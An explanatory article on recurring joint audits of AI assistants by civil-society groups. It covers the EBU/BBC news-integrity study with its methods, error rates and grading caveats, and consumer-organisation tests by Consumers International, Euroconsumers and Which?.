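# Repeated audits of AI products by coalitions of civil society organisations

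## What a recurring outside audit of an AI product is

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked four AI assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) the same 30 questions about the news. Their journalists graded the answers on a common scale, and the EBU and BBC published the grades that October in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an alliance of public broadcasters whose members include the BBC. An AI assistant is a product that answers questions in ordinary language. None of the 22 broadcasters had built any of the four assistants they tested. They typed their questions into the free versions and saved the answers.

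In a coalition audit, several organisations that did not build an AI product plan and carry out a test of it together. A round is one complete run of the audit, from choosing the questions to publishing the results. The audit recurs if the organisations later run another round, though the second round is of limited use unless its method is close enough to the first for readers to compare the results. Many groups test AI products, and some do so repeatedly, but few do so both jointly and repeatedly.

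The word "audit" can mislead here. Unlike a financial auditor, who can demand to see a company's records, the broadcasters had no power to demand anything and could examine only the AI products' answers.

### Who checks, and what they can see

AI companies test their own systems, and their staff can see more than anyone else, including unreleased versions, the training data and usage records. They can find a fault before release, fix it and test again. The companies also choose which results to publish, which is the main reason outsiders want to check.

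Some outside evaluators work with access that the company grants them. METR, a nonprofit research group in California, has tested several companies' models this way. Such evaluators may get a model before its release or see internal documents, but the company sets the terms and can refuse. Support for these arrangements seems to be growing. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, recounts a BBC interview in which the head of Microsoft AI described broad agreement that companies should submit to independent auditors with access to their systems. He added that the auditors could not be embedded in the companies. Full Fact agrees, but points out that scrutiny still has to be put in place once the need for it is recognised.

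Governments employ testers too. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has examined new models by agreement with the companies that make them. It concentrates on severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it is not the place to look for a verdict on whether a chatbot gives the right limit for a tax-free savings account. (Regulators are a separate case, since some of them can compel a company to hand over information.)

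Outside groups test only the public product. The great advantage of this outside-only testing is that it needs nobody's permission. A consumer organisation can test whatever it likes, whenever it likes, and publish the results however embarrassing they are. But the testers cannot see why an answer went wrong, or whether a thousand other users got the same one. They can establish that an assistant attributed a false claim to a real newspaper, though their explanation of how that happened will be mostly guesswork.

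### The product is more than the model

Most published measurements of AI describe models, the trained systems that products are built on. The deployed product is the service the public uses, including its search tool, settings, filters and any hidden instructions the company has added. Two products built on the same model can therefore give different answers.

Google's Gemini assistant and the AI Overviews at the top of its search pages, for example, both run on Gemini models. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin put the same 40 questions to both in September 2025 for Which?, a British consumer organisation, and reported that the answers differed in accuracy and quality, sometimes strikingly. Some questions produced no Overview. A few months earlier, the EBU and BBC had considered including Overviews in their study, but left them out because trials showed that Google often displayed none for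 current news.

An audit's results also depend on the product's settings. Laughlin notes that many assistants leave web search off until the user turns it on. When Which? asked OpenAI about its results, the company recommended that people researching consumer products select ChatGPT's built-in search tool. This is sensible advice, but many users will never read it, and an audit that followed it would describe the product as its maker would like people to use it. The EBU and BBC instead tested free versions on default settings, including the default model, because they judged this to be the most common experience. Their results therefore cannot show how well the paid versions perform. People probably make the opposite mistake more often, taking a high score for a company's best model as evidence of what a person with a free account will get.

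An audit of a publicly available AI assistant does not always reproduce the public's conditions exactly, because the pages that the assistant's search tool can reach may differ during the audit. Many of the 22 broadcasters try to block AI assistants from their websites. Those that did so lifted the blocks while they collected answers, so that they could see how the assistants handled their journalism. The assistants could therefore read material that they may not have been able to open a month earlier.

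Companies also often update their products without telling users. In the spring of 2025, the default model for free ChatGPT users was GPT-4o. By 16 October, days before the broadcasters published, it was a basic version of GPT-5. Gemini's default was still listed as 2.5 Flash. The broadcasters could not record a model name for Copilot or Perplexity at the time of testing because the free versions offered no choice of model, so only a product name and a range of dates identify what they tested. A quoted audit result needs its dates because companies have replaced most of the products that published rounds describe.

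### What a coalition adds

The most obvious gain from working as a coalition is language coverage, since no single newsroom could grade answers in Georgian, Lithuanian and Portuguese. The broadcasters worked in 14 languages, and 18 of the 22 organisations translated the shared questions before asking them.

Where an audit is carried out can affect what it finds, even among countries that share a language. In one of its tests, Which? found that chatbots tended to give information suited to the United States unless the question made clear that the user was in Britain. A tester in the United States would have had no reason to notice this. The Consumer Policy Research Centre (CPRC), an Australian body, took part in an international exercise in 2024. It similarly reports in *Lost in code* that consumer organisations around the world asked the same chatbots the same questions and got very different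 results.

A coalition also brings people who know the subject. Broadcasters, for example, can check an assistant's account of a story against their own reporting. One well-equipped organisation can manage this in its own field and country, as Which? did when staff from its money and legal helplines reviewed answers about money and law, but it cannot do so for eighteen countries.

Sharing the work makes these audits practical. In the broadcasters' study, 271 journalists reviewed 2,709 answers to the common questions, or about ten each. That would be a large project for one newsroom but is a manageable addition to the week's work for 22, although somebody still has to coordinate it. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that, with so many participants, they had to fix the questions further in advance than the BBC had done when it worked alone, and so included fewer stories that were still changing quickly.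 Assistants are known to struggle with such stories, so a larger coalition may set a slightly easier test.

The last gain is public standing. An AI company can dismiss a complaint from one publisher as a commercial grievance, but will find it harder to dismiss one from 22 publishers in 18 countries. The coalition's size deserves some weight, but a large coalition can still have an interest in the result. In their foreword, the broadcasters worry that assistants may be drawing audiences away from news publishers, and all 22 participants share that worry. Agreement among organisations with the same stake is weaker evidence than agreement among organisations with different stakes. Publishing the methods and questions does more to answer the suspicion of bias than having many members.

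### What repetition adds

A single audit round covers only a few weeks of a product's operation, so auditors cannot tell from it whether the company is about to fix a fault or the fault will persist for years.

Companies usually respond to a critical test by saying they are improving. Google told Which? that it uses examples of faulty Overviews to improve its systems, and OpenAI said it was making good progress on accuracy. Both statements may well be true, but an outsider can check them only by repeating the test later in much the same way and seeing whether the answers are better.

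A recurring audit also produces trend data, which is scarce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, finds that the standardised data needed to track progress over time does not exist for fairness, privacy or explainability.

A recurring audit can measure change only if its method stays the same. If a coalition changes its questions, graders and list of products between two rounds and the later score is higher, nobody can tell whether the products improved or the questions were easier. An assistant may also answer the same question differently on different days, so part of any gap between rounds may be chance. Full Fact has built its project around this problem. Its staff put the same questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks, and consistency is one of the five qualities they score.

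### An older model: joint product testing

Consumer organisations have pooled their tests for decades, mostly of products such as washing machines. They do this mainly through International Consumer Research & Testing (ICRT), a not-for-profit body that dates from 1990 and is owned entirely by its members. It has more than 30 members, which represent consumers in 34 countries. By its own account, it runs over 60 large continuous joint tests a year, along with many smaller single ones, and sends the products to around 50 independent laboratories. ICRT helps members design the test programme, and the members share the cost and each publish the results for their own readers. According to ICRT's *Our Work*, a member saves 30 to 99% of what it would pay to run the same test alone. Devex's *International Consumer Research & Testing Institute (ICRT)* reproduces a mission statement that also includes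 two things the AI audits mostly lack: a legal framework for joint testing, and common evaluation methods that members develop together and keep.

ICRT's *Application for membership of International Consumer Research & Testing* (2021) sets strict rules for members. They may not carry paid advertising in their publications or take money from anyone advancing a party-political cause, and no subsidy or sponsorship may influence their judgement. They must employ a scientist, engineer or similar graduate to handle test data. In 2021 the annual membership fee ranged from €6,000 for the smallest class of member to €143,424 for the largest.

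ICRT does not allow its members to give its comparative tests away, so readers have to register, subscribe or pay. A subscriber who pays for this year's washing machine test helps to fund next year's. Broadcasters and charities tend to publish their AI audits free of charge, so these reports bring in no money for a second round. This may be part of the reason why so few AI audits recur.

The comparison is limited because an AI assistant can change between the test and the publication of the results, whereas a washing machine tested in a laboratory is the same as the one in the shop and will stay the same. ICRT's description of its work mentions cars, electronics and garden tools, among many other products, but not AI assistants.

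### How few audits meet both conditions

Consumers International, a worldwide federation of consumer groups, ran a joint test of chatbots for *The Consumer Experience of Generative AI* (2024). Thirty-five of its member organisations entered a common set of prompts into three chatbots that could draw on outside sources, and used a shared guide to report what they saw. The federation says this was neither a representative sample nor a controlled trial.

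Two other joint efforts are smaller. In 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). *AIMAC*, by McErlean and Devon, presents a benchmark from the software company ServiceNow and the GAAD Foundation, an accessibility nonprofit. The benchmark checks whether disabled people could use the web pages that AI models write.

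| Audit | Several organisations? | Repeated with a comparable method? |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC: news questions, May–June 2025 | Yes, 22 broadcasters | Only in the BBC's case |
| Consumers International: chatbot exercise, 2024 | Yes, 35 members | No second round known |
| Abu-Fadel: NPR and NewsGuard propaganda test, 2026 | Yes, two | No second round known |
| McErlean and Devon: AIMAC, since May 2025 | Yes, two | In part: new models join the list |
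| Laughlin: Which? test, September 2025 | No | No: another Which? test covered a different set of tools |
| Full Fact: daily questions over ten weeks | No | Not yet: first report of a planned series |

AIMAC looks like the best candidate. It marks models with software, so it can mark new ones the same way as old ones, and its list has grown from 37 models to at least 43 by ServiceNow's count. But AIMAC tests models, and the products people use to build websites may behave differently.

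The press release for the broadcasters' study, EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), calls it a "second round", after one that the BBC ran alone and published in February 2025. It was the second round only for the BBC and the first for the other 21 broadcasters, and the full report acknowledges that the coalition's results cannot be compared directly with the BBC's earlier ones. The EBU said at the time that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it called for AI companies to be held accountable for the accuracy of the news they generate, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 study.

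## News: how public broadcasters test AI assistants

The broadcasters' audit began as a BBC project. In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, with instructions to use BBC News articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the subjects then graded the answers. *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) lists seven criteria: accuracy, attribution of sources, impartiality, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialisation, context, and how the answer represented BBC content.

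In February 2025, the BBC reported significant issues in 51% of the answers. The figure was 91% with lesser faults included, according to Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses to news questions*. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced a factual error. In one answer, Gemini said the NHS recommends that smokers quit by some method other than vaping, when the NHS recommends vaping to smokers who want to quit. The BBC also found that 13% of quotations credited to its articles were wrong or invented, though the numbers are small. Tobitt gives eight such quotations, against 62 answers that quoted the BBC.

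A month later the EBU published *Q&A with Peter Archer*, an interview by Borchardt (2025) with the head of the BBC's generative AI programme. Archer said he had expected some inaccuracy but perhaps not this much. He added that none of the four assistants was much better or worse than the others, which he took as a sign of trouble in the underlying technology. That seems to understate the differences between them, since the results ran from just above 40% for Perplexity to more than 60% for Gemini. Archer planned to repeat the study, and hoped to include other newsrooms, to find out whether the assistants would improve over time and whether newsrooms working in smaller languages would see the same faults or more of them.

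### Thirty questions, 23 sets of answers

The EBU's members supplied the other newsrooms. To find questions that would work in 18 countries, the EBU and BBC started with the questions that BBC audiences most often typed into search, and added data from the EBU. They kept the 30 for which the most participants had published something an assistant could cite. They did not choose questions for their difficulty or try to trick the assistants. The core questions are short and blunt, such as "Who is the Pope?", "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "Why do people hate Tesla?" Some broadcasters added their own questions about local stories, but the headline figures exclude these.

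Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, staff at each broadcaster opened a new chat for every question. They put a short instruction before the question, such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and saved the answer's text and links. The 22 broadcasters produced 23 sets of answers, because Yle in Finland worked in both Finnish and Swedish. Each set covered 30 questions to four assistants, for a possible total of 2,760 answers. The coordinators dropped refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody graded, in some cases because journalists fell ill, which left 2,709.

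Excluding refusals could make an assistant that declines hard questions look better than it is. In this round it made almost no difference, because the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 core and custom questions, or about 0.5%. In one refusal, Copilot said it could not discuss the Frosta case, in which a doctor in a small Norwegian town was accused of abusing patients. NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster, considered the case one of the country's biggest stories that year.

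The sample of 2,709 answers is large enough to compare the four assistants with each other, but the answers all respond to the same 30 questions, at least five of which name Donald Trump. The share of answers with a significant issue varied widely between questions. Excluding sourcing problems, it was 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 9% for a question about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could easily have changed the overall result by several percentage points.

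### Where "some" ends and "significant" begins

The journalists did not know which assistant had written the answer in front of them. They rated each answer on five criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the facts are right and any direct quotations match the source.
- **Sourcing:** whether the sources that the assistant provides support its claims.
- **Opinion and fact:** whether a reader can tell one from the other, and whose opinion it is.
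- **Editorialisation:** whether the assistant has added a view or value judgement that readers could mistake for the broadcaster's own.
- **Context:** whether the answer gives a non-expert enough information, and enough of the relevant perspectives, to understand the matter.

The possible ratings were "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know". For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor errors that "would not materially mislead the reader", while "significant issues" meant errors that "could materially mislead the reader". Because the second definition says "could" rather than "would", a journalist who thinks an error might mislead, but is not sure it would, should choose "significant issues". This standard is strict but reasonable for news.

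An answer with no direct link to a specific page was counted as having a significant sourcing issue, even if every statement in it was true. One significant issue on any criterion was enough to include an answer in the headline figure of 45%. That figure therefore combines answers that are badly wrong with answers that are right but give the reader no direct link to check.

The coordinators tried to get 271 journalists to apply the same standard. They sent out written and video briefings, with examples on either side of the line between "some" and "significant" for each criterion. They also told the journalists to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant produced it, so that an assistant would not lose marks if the story later changed.

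### A faulty answer, criterion by criterion

On 4 June 2025 Radio France asked Gemini, in French, whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini answered that he allegedly had, according to a Radio France segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts", and repeated a lewd joke from the segment about Musk's right arm. It also mentioned a Wikipedia page about controversies surrounding Musk, and described the gesture as part of his appeals to white supremacists, antisemites and conspiracy theorists.

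The Radio France segment is satire. The link Gemini attached to it led to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, which contained none of this information. The answer did not link to the Wikipedia page. That page credited the claim about Musk's appeals to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*, so a reader would have struggled to find out who had made the claim.

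The EBU and BBC describe these faults at length but do not publish the journalist's rating on each criterion. The ratings in the last column below are inferred by applying their definitions to the faults they describe.

| Criterion | What was wrong | Rating that the definitions suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: facts | A comic routine serves as evidence; the evaluator wrote that the answer spread false information in Radio France's name | Significant |
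| Accuracy: quotations | Gemini changed the tense of a quotation and added "non, non"; the meaning survives | Some |
| Sourcing | One link leads to the wrong publisher, and the Wikipedia claim has no link | Significant |
| Opinion and fact | A joke, and a contested view of Musk's motives, both appear as fact | Significant |
| Editorialisation | Radio France really did broadcast the joke, so Gemini did not add it | None or some |
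| Context | "Zero context, nothing", in the evaluator's words | Significant |

The evaluators also objected to the answer's tone, for which the audit had no criterion. The answer counts once in the total of answers with a significant issue, however many faults it has, just as an accurate list of World Cup hosts without a link would have.

### What the journalists found

Overall, 45% of the core answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. The table shows the share of answers with a significant issue for each assistant. The EBU and BBC published the counts behind these percentages, so readers can separate factual errors from faulty quotations.

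| Significant issues (%) | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 37 | 36 | 76 | 30 | 45 |
| Sourcing | 15 | 24 | 72 | 15 | 31 |
| Accuracy: facts only | 18 | 20 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Accuracy: quotations (answers with quotations) | 4 | 11 | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Context | 23 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| Opinion and fact | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Editorialisation (answers that drew on the broadcaster) | 3 | 4 | 11 | 7 | 6 |

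The published accuracy figure of 20% combines facts and quotations. On this measure, all the assistants fell between 18% and 22%.

Gemini did far worse than the other three assistants overall, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. Sourcing problems explain nearly all of the gap, so the 76% is not a rate of factual error. On plain facts, Gemini had the lowest share of significant issues of the four. That result calls for some caution, because 42% of Gemini's answers had no direct link, and errors are harder to catch when an answer gives the journalist nothing to check. Gemini also raises the average; without it, about 34% of answers had a significant issue.

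The headline of the EBU press release, that assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time, invites the same misreading. A true answer with no link may be unhelpful, but it does not misrepresent the news. A figure in the full study is much closer to what the headline describes. Of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% contained significant inaccuracies in what they drew from it. That rate is still bad, but it is a third of the headline figure.

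Many of the factual errors came from out-of-date information. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in answer to at least one broadcaster. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. Another Copilot answer relied on a 2006 BBC article to describe a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way. Other answers gave a correct number without the context needed to understand it. VRT, a Belgian broadcaster, found ChatGPT stating that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024 (11%). According to the cited source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29 (86%).

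The journalists did not grade human-written summaries or pages of search results on the same scale, so assistants with these error rates could still be better than what people would otherwise use. The EBU and BBC concede that all media organisations occasionally make errors of these types. NPR and NewsGuard did compare chatbots with search engines, in a propaganda test published in August 2026. For example, when Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a monastery in Kyiv, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, as Abu-Fadel recounts. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test used different questions and scoring, so its results neither confirm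 nor refute the 45% figure.

### Why the broadcasters' results differ so much

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. The range was 8% to 40% for accuracy issues and 14% to 51% for sourcing issues.

Each set contained only about 120 answers, so some of this spread is due to chance. If every broadcaster had faced the same underlying rate of 45%, most sets would fall between roughly 36% and 54%. The range is much too wide for chance alone, so either the answers or the people grading them must also have differed.

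Language is the obvious explanation, and there is some evidence for it. Assistants were less likely to leave out links altogether when they answered in English. A computer can count links, so this finding does not depend on anybody's judgement. GPB, the Georgian broadcaster, also noticed that most answers relied on English-language material even when its staff had asked for Georgian sources.

But language alone cannot explain the differences between broadcasters' results. Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's international broadcaster, ran its test in English, and DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reports that 53% of the answers it received had significant issues. The BBC also tested in English and found 37%, including its custom questions. The assistants may have handled the two websites differently, or DW's journalists may have graded more strictly. The EBU and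 BBC accept that differences in grading probably contributed, but they published no measure of rater agreement that would show how much. They also say they did not design the study to compare countries or languages, so it is not a sound basis for ranking them.

The study only partly answers Archer's question about smaller languages. Newsrooms in every language found serious faults, but the results cannot show whether the faults are worse in some languages than in others.

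### The effect of the prompt and the lifted blocks

The EBU and BBC began test questions with the instruction "Use Radio France sources where possible", which few members of the public would do, to see what the assistants did with their journalism. They report that the instruction did not stop the assistants from using other publishers, and the journalists did not mark answers down for using them.

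Even so, the instruction seems to have caused some of the faults that the journalists recorded. GPB asked Perplexity about Musk's salute and told it to use the broadcaster's site, 1tv.ge. Perplexity found nothing there about a salute and concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, Musk had not made one. This error probably would not have occurred if GPB had just asked the question, and neither would the answers that wrongly said a broadcaster had published nothing on a subject.

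The problem is most serious for Gemini. In 54% of its answers, evaluators found phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with no link to the organisation named. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have been complying with the instruction in words only. If they are right, the study's most striking result is partly due to an instruction that ordinary users do not type. The weakness is still real, because the other three assistants received the same instruction and rarely responded this way. How often it would appear without the instruction is unknown, and a few hundred answers collected without it would have helped greatly to settle the question.

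The effect of lifting the blocks is harder to assess. Lifting them probably helped the assistants' scores, because they could read the journalism itself and rely less on second-hand accounts. But Archer drew nearly the opposite lesson from the BBC's first study, telling Borchardt that making content available can lead to its distortion. Nobody ran the questions with the blocks in place, so the size and even the direction of the effect are guesses.

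### Who checked the graders

After the journalists finished, a project team at each broadcaster reviewed every "significant" rating to check that the evidence was clear and the classification correct. The teams also checked that journalists had logged sourcing issues properly. They resolved inconsistencies by comparing similar cases and, where necessary, consulting the original journalist or the central team. The central team then did its own review.

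The EBU and BBC describe no matching check on answers that a journalist had passed as having no issues. Checking only the flagged answers removes false alarms but not missed errors, so it should lower the reported rate. Journalists probably missed some errors, because they reported that a single answer could take several hours to work through, and people with that much to check will miss things. This flaw probably worked in AI companies' favour, so it gives little support to a company that complains of harsh treatment.

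Hiding the assistants' names was a sensible precaution against favouritism, but it may have been only partly effective. The broadcasters describe Copilot's answers as short, Perplexity's as loaded with links, and Gemini's as inconsistent in style. A journalist who had read a dozen answers from each assistant could probably have guessed which one wrote them. The journalists also knew that every answer came from an AI product, which hiding the names could not change.

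### The broadcasters' stake in the result

The broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences and bargain with the companies behind them over the use of their journalism. CBC/Radio-Canada, whose English and French services each graded a set of answers, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The EBU and BBC disclose the lawsuit in a passage on ChatGPT's heavy use of Wikipedia, but do not discuss it as a conflict of interest.

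The broadcasters are open about what they want. In their foreword, they call for publishers to have more control over whether and how assistants use their content, and for regulators to consider the prominence of public service media in AI assistants. DW's director general, Barbara Massing, welcomed the study, arguing that publishers cannot go on producing high-quality journalism without proper attribution. In July 2026, at an event alongside a United Nations meeting on AI governance, the EBU called for governments to recognise public service media as a "trust anchor" in their AI rules. Advanced Television cited the 45% figure alongside that request in its coverage.

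The broadcasters' own interests don't make their grades wrong, but they do suggest which grades to trust most. When a link is missing, readers cannot check the claim, and the publisher also loses a visit. The editorialisation criterion protects the broadcaster's name as much as the reader's understanding. Broadcasters have the most to gain on sourcing, which also contributed most to the headline result. Their interest matters less on accuracy, because anyone can check facts such as whether Francis was still pope.

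The broadcasters took steps to guard against their own bias. They drew the questions from real searches, hid the assistants' names, rechecked the accusations and published the counts. They also reported that the BBC's own figure had improved since its first study, even though this didn't help their case. The best remedy is one the BBC itself proposed in February 2025, when, as Tobitt reports, it called for a regulator or research institute to regularly and independently evaluate the accuracy of news on AI platforms.

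### The Toolkit

The broadcasters published EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) alongside the results. It sets out what a good answer to a news question requires: accuracy, context, a clear line between opinion and fact, and proper sourcing. It also lists 38 "failure modes", or ways in which answers go wrong, in seven groups. Each failure mode has a definition and at least one real example from the study, and the groups come with short checklists of what good answers look like.

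Engineers can't act on a complaint as vague as "inaccurate", so the Toolkit distinguishes invented facts from outdated ones, confused chronology, false causal claims and faulty logic. It lists 14 ways sourcing can fail, including links to pages that never existed. NRK worries that readers who follow such a link will think the broadcaster has quietly deleted a story.

The final group covers faults that the five criteria missed or caught only indirectly, including the tone problem in Gemini's answer about Musk. One ChatGPT answer named a young victim in a Norwegian court case, although the Norwegian press had generally withheld the name because of the victim's age. Perplexity answered a Ukrainian question in Bulgarian. Assistants may also adjust their answers to fit the wording of a question, but the EBU says its examples of this are only suggestive because it did not design the study to test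 leading questions.

The Toolkit is intended for AI companies, newsrooms, researchers and interested members of the public. For the companies, it works best as a checklist. It does not give the frequency of each failure mode or rank them by severity, so a company with limited time could not use it to decide what to fix first. Others also could not run it as a test without extra work, because neither document includes the full list of core questions, although a patient reader can piece together nearly all of it from the examples.

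### No third round so far

The EBU had hoped to continue the tests on a rolling basis, but by early December 2026 neither it nor the BBC had published a third round or an automated version on its website.

The 45% figure applies to the free versions available in spring 2025, which are now old. The rate may be higher or lower for the assistants that people use today.

The main obstacle to another round is probably labour. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that their method depends heavily on journalists reading answers one at a time, and that it needs further development before it could serve as a regular benchmark. They would also like to vary the wording of the questions, add some that try to provoke mistakes, and refine the scoring. Each change would probably improve the test, but it would also make the next results harder to compare with this round's unless the broadcasters keep some of the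 old questions and the old scoring.

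## Consumer protection: tests by consumer organisations

Consumer organisations jointly tested chatbots more than a year before the 22 broadcasters did. In early 2024, members of Consumers International in 19 countries put a fixed set of prompts to three chatbots. Their test covered slightly more countries than the broadcasters' audit but was otherwise much smaller. It produced 33 usable responses from participants, while the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers.

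Consumers International ran the exercise for World Consumer Rights Day (15 March). The organisation's *Can we trust AI chatbots?* explains that each participant used only one of the three chatbots and filled in a survey about its answers. CPRC, one of the Australian participants, names the chatbots as Perplexity, You and Google Bard. Google has since turned Bard into Gemini, so the results are out of date.

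The prompts CPRC describes included a question about medicine for a two-year-old with a fever, a request to summarise a paragraph on manipulative web design, and a request to explain why "buy now, pay later" credit should not be regulated, using only information from Consumers International.

Participants looked for two kinds of invented content: factual hallucinations, which contradict the real world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from what the prompt asked for. The table shows the share of respondents who reported each kind.

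| Task | Factual | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 12% | 34% |
| Forming an argument | 33% | 52% |
| Summarising a text | 12% | 27% |

The high figures for arguments may be partly due to the credit prompt, which asked for a case against regulation that Consumers International had apparently never published. In CPRC's trial, the chatbot You noted this but listed pros and cons anyway. Perplexity said it would cite Consumers International, then cited other sources. These are real failures, but they show how chatbots handle impossible requests, which are a minority.

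Participants also checked whether answers included citations and whether those citations were valid. Between 46% and 56% of answers included citations, depending on the prompt, but with 33 respondents that is a difference of only about three people. Each chatbot had only about eleven testers, too few to support a ranking, and Consumers International did not publish one.

Participants found some bias in all three chatbots and often reported a North American slant in the brands and sources that the answers used. All three chatbots warned users against relying on them for medical advice, but many answers then gave it.

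It is not entirely clear who took part. Consumers International counts 35 participating members but lists only 25 organisations. It also reports the respondents' ages and sexes, so some organisations probably had more than one respondent. Most respondents were comfortable with technology. 64% said they would use their chatbot again, but only 39% were comfortable with other consumers using it.

Consumers International concedes that this was not a controlled trial, that its criteria were not comprehensive, that participants formed their own impressions of the answers, and that a chatbot could still have problems when a participant found none. This last caution is correct, but it makes it hard for any result to count in a chatbot's favour.

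Consumers International does not appear to have repeated the exercise. *Consumer Voices in Action* (2026), a review of its work in the first half of that year, reports a survey of members' opinions about AI but no new chatbot test. In the survey, 52% of members expected AI to be good for consumers and 42% trusted it. The exercise was probably not repeated because it was part of a campaign for World Consumer Rights Day, which has a new theme each year. The theme was AI in 2024 and product safety by 2026.

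### A question with a known answer

In July 2023, Euroconsumers, a group of national consumer organisations, published the results of an earlier and even smaller joint test. Testers in Italy, Spain, Portugal and Belgium asked Microsoft's Bing Chat which vacuum cleaner the Euroconsumers member in their country recommended. According to Euroconsumers' *The misleading maze of Bing Chat* (2023), all four answers were wrong. Some of the suggested products were no longer on sale, and the same question could produce a quite different answer at another time. The four organisations complained to their national consumer authorities about misleading commercial practices.

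Four answers to one question are too few to estimate an error rate, but the design is clever because each organisation knew for certain what it had recommended. The graders did not have to argue over what counts as "significant", and the question worked in every country even though the right answer differed.

The test's weakness is that consumers seldom ask what a consumer organisation thinks. These organisations also tend to reserve their test results for paying members, so Bing Chat may not have been able to read the current recommendations. Euroconsumers does not say whether it could. If Bing Chat couldn't read them, it should have said it didn't know, and the test mostly exposed its failure to do so, which matters but is a different fault from misreading a page.

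Euroconsumers also had its own interest in the result, because wrong answers attributed to its members could damage their reputation, and correct ones might let people avoid paying for a subscription.

### What a Which? score measures

Which? worked alone, but its account of its method is more detailed than that of either joint exercise. For its 40-question test in September 2025, its researchers used a virtual Windows computer with a British internet address. They reset it to the same starting point between runs so that earlier questions would not affect later answers. The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Each area included one question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording.

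Which? released the results on 18 November 2025, according to MLex's *Meta AI, ChatGPT among AI chatbots giving risky advice* (2025). The Star's *'Glaring errors'*, a news agency story, reported that Perplexity gave 72% "correct answers" and that Meta AI came last with 54%. Which? itself published figures of 71% and 55%. The one-point differences hardly matter, but the story's mistake in describing the figures as shares of correct answers does.

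Each score combines experts' marks for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and "ethical responsibility", which mostly concerns whether an answer includes suitable warnings. An assistant that scored 71% may therefore have made mistakes in more or fewer than 29% of its answers.

Which? later ran a separate test of five tools, using 15 money questions. It gives no date for this test, but its article cites a February survey of members and quotes an OpenAI statement that mentions GPT-5.5, which puts publication in 2026. The table shows the overall scores from both tests and the accuracy marks that Which? published for the money questions.

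| Tool | September 2025, 40 questions: overall (%) | 2026, 15 money questions: overall (%) | 2026: accuracy only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 | 60 | 58 |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 | 63 | 61 |
| Gemini | 69 | 68 | 67 |
| Copilot | 68 | 66 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | 64 | 60 | 58 |
| Meta AI | 55 | Not tested | Not tested |

In the money test, experts gave each answer up to 20 marks on each of five criteria, so an answer with no marks for accuracy could in principle still score 80 out of 100. In practice it would probably score lower, because an expert is unlikely to find a wrong answer very useful. But warnings can change the total even when the facts in an answer stay the same. Perplexity scored 47% for ethical responsibility and Gemini 69%. If Perplexity had matched Gemini on that criterion alone, its overall score would have risen from 60% to 64%, putting it ahead of AI Overviews.

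The AI Overviews score from September 2025 covers only 28 of the 40 questions, because Google showed no Overview for the other 12 (30%). Which? adjusted the score in proportion and considers it comparable with the others. It is comparable only if the 12 missing questions were about as hard as the rest, and Google may well withhold Overviews when its system's confidence in the answer is lowest. Laughlin reports that Overviews did better than the Gemini assistant on law and health, and worse on money and consumer rights.

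### Why the two tests are not a series

Perplexity fell from first place to joint last between the two Which? tests and lost 11 points. This does not establish that Perplexity got worse, because the 2026 test asked only about money. The published September scores do not show how Perplexity did on money alone, so it may always have been weak there.

Which? also changed its marking scheme. It merged relevance and usefulness into one criterion, added honesty, and based the new scheme partly on HELM, a framework from Stanford University for evaluating language models. This change probably matters less than the new questions, but it is enough to rule out comparing the totals. Which? could have started a series by repeating the money questions from September and marking the answers in the old way.

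Even within one test, small gaps between tools mean little. Google objected that 15 queries were not a representative sample, which is a fair criticism of the test's rates and rankings. Josh Wilson, the Which? journalist who ran the money test, gave a reasonable defence of it in *Can AI replace financial advice?*, an interview with Rowe on the organisation's podcast. He called the results a snapshot and said that other people would not get exactly the same answers. But he argued that the scope for harm would still be enormous even if only one user in ten or twenty received answers as bad as these.

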